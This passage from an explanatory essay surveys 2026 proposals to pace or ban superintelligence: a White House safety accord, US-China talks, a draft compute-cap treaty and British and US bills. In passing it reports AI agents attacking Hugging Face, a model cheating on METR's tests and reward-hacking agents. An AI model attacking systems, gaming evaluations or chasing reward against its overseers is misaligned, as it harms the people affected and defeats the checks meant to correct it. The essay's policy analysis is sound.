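
Vance's question raises the same problem as the payoff table, with countries in place of laboratories. It is a good argument against pausing alone, but both countries would be better off with a joint pause if they could verify it, so it is a poor argument against trying to negotiate one. The administration also has an economic reason to be reluctant. According to Axios, companies tied to expectations about AI make up about 40 per cent of the US stock market's value, so even a safe and well-run slowdown could make many voters poorer.

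Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, objects that slowing down does too little, because it leaves the threat of extinction in place. If a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, building it two years later would only postpone extinction. If the risk were instead 20 per cent, and safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it would still be about 16 per cent after two extra years.

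Whether that is a fair criticism of Amodei depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. If research halved the remaining risk each year, it would fall from 20 per cent to 5 in two years. Amodei expects something like the faster rate, and Miotti sees no good reason to rely on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe good practice and moderate caution can make the danger acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing while setting an example. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate".

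Both kinds of critic agree that pacing is an unstable compromise. Slowing down wastes time and money if superintelligence isn't dangerous, and isn't enough if superintelligence is nearly certain to be fatal. Pacing makes most sense when the risk is serious but research can lower it within a few years. It also makes sense for someone who doesn't know which of these cases is true, since the extra time could help them find out.

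### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

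Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the following schedule:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter |
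| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

In early December, the accord was a set of promises with deadlines still to come. The controls might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord is a safety measure rather than a form of pacing, because nothing in the schedule limits how capable the models may become or how fast.

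The accord is also weaker than Amodei's first step because each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a client for work has some reason to be lenient. Accountants face the same conflict, but governments deal with it through licensing, legal duties and penalties, which a voluntary accord lacks. The accord's effectiveness will depend largely on how much the auditors can see and whether they may publish their findings.

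### The dialogue with China

The United States and China agreed in September to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised the dialogue would meet by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in a speech on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wants to prevent misunderstandings, and warns against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

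Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump told reporters minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

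If one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's power grid, a quick explanation through an incident channel might stop the victim from treating it as an act of war. But the channel would report failures after they happened, and a joint pause would need each side to know that the other had stopped training. Neither government has publicly agreed to limit training or to let the other inspect its data centres.

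Chip controls make such an agreement harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Amodei supports controls like these because he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the democracies. They reduce what China could gain by racing while American companies paused, but they also make pacing look like a plan to keep China behind. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

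China's suspicion is understandable, because a pause that keeps countries in their current positions favors whichever is ahead. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips that inspectors could monitor. The November controls do the opposite. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss an agreement in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

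## Bills and draft treaties to ban superintelligence

Andrea Miotti and his group, ControlAI, want a law or treaty that bans building superintelligence, rather than one that paces its development. The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. More than 71,000 people have signed it, over twice as many as signed the 2023 pause letter.

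The signatories want the prohibition to stay in force until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The ban would therefore end when people had learned enough, rather than after a fixed period such as six months. The public could also refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered safe, which partly answers the complaint that developers are gambling with other people's lives. But the signatories don't say who would judge either condition. If 90 per cent of researchers thought a design was safe and 10 per cent expected it to kill everyone, governments might disagree about whether that was a consensus.

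### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted an agreement to put such a prohibition into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) centers on limits to the computation used to train a model. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was also based on such limits.

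Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. OpenAI has never published the total for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25. The limits in the draft compare with that figure as follows:

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to 1/2,000 |
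| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques | 1/2,000 to 1/20 |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than 1/20 |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Prohibited | More than 1/200 |

GPT-4's training was therefore about 20 times over the limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded it. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not retrain them extensively. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, and because they expected training methods to improve before any treaty took effect.

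Countries would also have to move most AI chips into registered buildings. The rule would apply to any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, two years to perform 10^24 and 40 years to match GPT-4's training. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its larger groups of chips, and would then update the register every 90 days.

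The draft also bans some research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many unregistered sites, and on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider these ones necessary, because better methods would let developers build more capable models within the limit.

The agreement has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and there was a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but say nobody knows whether it would be enough. They also doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the safety research, since a system capable of solving the hardest problems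 might already be dangerous.

### Inspection and enforcement

The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council, which could later admit other members. A technical body under the council would keep the chip register and adjust the limits. Both countries would have inspectors at the registered buildings and keep using their own satellites and spies. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and officials would interview researchers who had worked on the forbidden topics.

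Either country could also ask for an inspection of a suspicious site that wasn't on the register. If the whole council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would make the other side suspicious without settling whether the suspicion was justified.

If a country or company seemed to be building a superintelligence anyway, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions first. A member with credible evidence could act without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

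A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, it could still face an attack, as could a country that never joined.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a US bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites the attack on Hugging Face and the promises that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had made to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. A law would replace promises that companies can withdraw, as Anthropic did in February.

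According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* an AI would count as a superintelligence if it matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. An AI would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor the most capable systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

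People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the two call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says this could mean losing authorisation to operate and forfeiting assets connected with the offence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

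Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In early November it was still in committee, and unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January. Sanders plans to revive it then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

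### Alex Sobel's bill

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes him telling MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". ControlAI drafted the bill with a parliamentary lawyer. Its page *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls a British ban a first step towards an international agreement.

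Sobel's definition covers any AI that can seriously damage Britain's security by defeating or evading the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't compare AI with people.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligent AI intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Having good intentions or following voluntary safety codes would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

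The draft also covers what ControlAI calls precursors. Suppliers of computing power would tell the government who was using it. Developers would have to take precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Inspectors could test a system without letting its developer watch, which would make it harder to train a model to pass.

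The draft would make automating AI research a crime in itself, with the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence. This provision would probably affect companies soonest, because they already use AI to help build new AI systems. They could continue only if people approved the aims and methods at each important stage.

The draft would apply only to work that people do in Britain or direct from there. It would cover Google DeepMind's research in London, but not a system that an American company builds and manages in the United States. The draft would therefore require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold or co-host at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject.

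The bill has not become law, and bills from individual MPs rarely do without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. The government has said it will legislate on AI where necessary, but without stifling innovation.

### Defining superintelligence before it exists

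According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told the House of Lords that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it. This disagreement is a problem for a criminal law, because people need to know in advance what it forbids.

The US definition leaves much to interpretation. Suppose a model does 80 of 100 office tasks better than the average adult, but only 30 better than a professional in the field. Whether it matches human performance "across a broad range" depends on which humans the court compares it with and how many tasks are enough. An AI that only matches humans is also less capable than what most researchers call superintelligence. On a loose reading, the permanent ban could cover chatbots that people already use.

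ControlAI avoids that comparison by asking what an AI could do to the state, but the answer also depends on the state. If Britain improved its computer security, an illegal AI might become legal without being changed. Letting an AI try to defeat the police and the army would be too dangerous a test, so a court would have to rely on tests of separate abilities. Those results can be hard to interpret when a model cheats, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

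A law can avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding something people can measure. In a Lords debate in January 2026 on an international moratorium, one speaker pointed to the 14-day rule, which forbids scientists from growing human embryos in the laboratory for longer than two weeks. According to Westminster Brief, the speaker noted that a British committee proposed the rule long before anyone could keep an embryo alive for that long. The rule works partly because inspectors only have to count days rather than decide when an embryo becomes a person.

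Scher and colleagues use computation in the same way. They define a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors wouldn't have to prove that a system met this definition, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence. This makes the rule much clearer, but it protects people only if dangerous systems need more computation than the limits allow.

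### Computation and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. The figures in the table come from applying that rate to GPT-4 and assuming that the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Years of progress since GPT-4 | Operations needed to match it | H100 chips needed to train it in 100 days |
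|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 5,850 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 217 |
| 5 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 24 |
| 6 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 8 |

After three years, a developer could match GPT-4 without exceeding the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. After six years, eight chips would be enough, and a cluster that small wouldn't have to be registered. Training a model of that size without approval would still break the treaty, but inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

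GPT-4 was not capable enough to cause extinction, but the same reasoning applies to a system that is. Suppose training a superintelligence would take 10^27 operations with today's methods, a thousand times the limit. If the computation needed keeps falling at the same rate, training would fit within the limit after about six years. If a research ban slowed efficiency gains to 10 per cent a year, that would take about 72 years. A halt lasting decades therefore depends mainly on stopping research, which is much harder to observe than a building full of chips.

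Progress might not be steady either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could make the limit far too high before anyone had time to lower it. Governments could set the limit very low from the start, but that would forbid more harmless work.

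Limits on training also don't restrict how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, Amodei warned that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty would also have to provide for monitoring how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues expected this to be harder and more intrusive than monitoring training, which is one reason they wanted governments to act soon.

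Computation is still a useful measure because large training runs are hard to hide, but a limit on computation that works at first could later fail even if everyone complies.

### Would China and other countries comply?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but no other country did, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore needs almost every capable country to join or give in to pressure from those that have joined.

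Sobel argues in an article for PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. If governments believed this, they would have little reason to cheat on a ban, since winning the race would destroy the winner too. But a government that expected to control its superintelligence would see a chance to dominate its rivals. For a ban to hold, China would therefore have to see that the United States had really stopped, and both governments would have to be convinced that nobody can control a superintelligence.

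Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was willing to halt development in 2025, and talks between Trump and Xi since then have not produced any agreement to limit training. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and sharing the locations of large data centres, and adding restrictions as trust grows. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 is one such step.

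If China did sign, some of its promises would be much easier to check than others. Limits on large data centres would be among the easier ones, because these centres use a lot of electricity and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A secret project with many employees also risks a leak. If each of 200 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent for ten people.

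Those figures depend on how safe people feel speaking up. If fear of punishment reduced each person's chance of doing so to 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposing a project with 200 employees would be only 18 per cent. This is why protection and asylum for whistleblowers matter so much in the draft. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. An agreement could therefore be fairly reliable against large projects that use today's methods, but much less so against small projects that have found better ones.

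### Concentrated power and the risk of war

Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide which AI the rest of the world could build, and either could block a change to the rules. Other members could attend some discussions and suggest amendments but could not vote. The authorities would also track scientists' jobs and might place auditors in their workplaces. A government could misuse these powers to silence its critics.

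Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative would concentrate power much more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to be controllable. It matters less if, as Scher and colleagues fear, nobody would control the superintelligence. In that case, the better defence of the treaty is that people can recover from bad government but not from extinction.

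The national bills pose less of this danger because courts and legislatures could check the officials who enforce them. ControlAI's draft would let the home secretary order a developer to stop work even if it has broken no law. But each order would last at most six months, and the home secretary would have to give parliament reasons for renewing it.

Military enforcement is the treaty's most dangerous feature. Scher and colleagues cite strikes on Iraqi weapons sites in 1998 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. If neither power would take that risk, the threat of force would mainly restrain weaker countries. A country already breaking the treaty might also break its promise not to retaliate.

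Governments could also attack by mistake. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of chemical and biological weapons that turned out not to exist. A data centre running ordinary software may look the same from the air as one training a banned model, and a government that believed everyone was about to die might attack before checking which it was.

Scher and colleagues want the threat to be explicit so that nobody misjudges it, and they expect it to make actual attacks unlikely. Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on how one compares war with extinction. Suppose the treaty lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of a war that kills 2 billion people by four points. In a world of 8 billion people, it would prevent 80 million deaths on average and cause the same number. Someone who counts only people now alive would see no net benefit,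 while someone who also counts future generations would favour the treaty, because the war would leave survivors who could have descendants.

### What a ban would leave legal

A treaty like this would not restrict most current uses of AI. People could keep using existing chatbots, and developers could train small models without permission. Scher and colleagues also want to encourage AI for specific jobs such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs and driving cars. The technical body could allow such systems even if their training exceeded the limit.

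These exceptions would help some people waiting for cures, but the treaty would still forbid a general research assistant much better than today's, even one that could help find a cure.

The US bill is stricter than the treaty on superintelligence but more flexible on less capable models. It has no conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence, so even a design that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal until Congress changed the law. But after the pause, the new department could approve advanced models below that level, whereas the treaty would prohibit large training runs for general-purpose models for as long as it lasted.

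None of the three proposals bans giving an AI a badly specified goal. They define superintelligence by what a system can do, so they would forbid a superintelligence even if its goal were perfect. They would allow weaker systems with badly specified goals, such as the boat that circled a lagoon for points. They would also allow a small agent that a utility company trained to reduce power cuts, even if switching off the grid's safety systems would increase its reward.

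The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an intermediate case. OpenAI's internal model was probably far over the treaty's computing limit, so developers could not have trained it if the treaty had been in force. The US bill's new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. ControlAI's draft would require developers to take precautions against improving a model's hacking skills. Either bill could therefore reduce the damage a capable agent might do with a bad goal, but developers would still have to correct the goal themselves.
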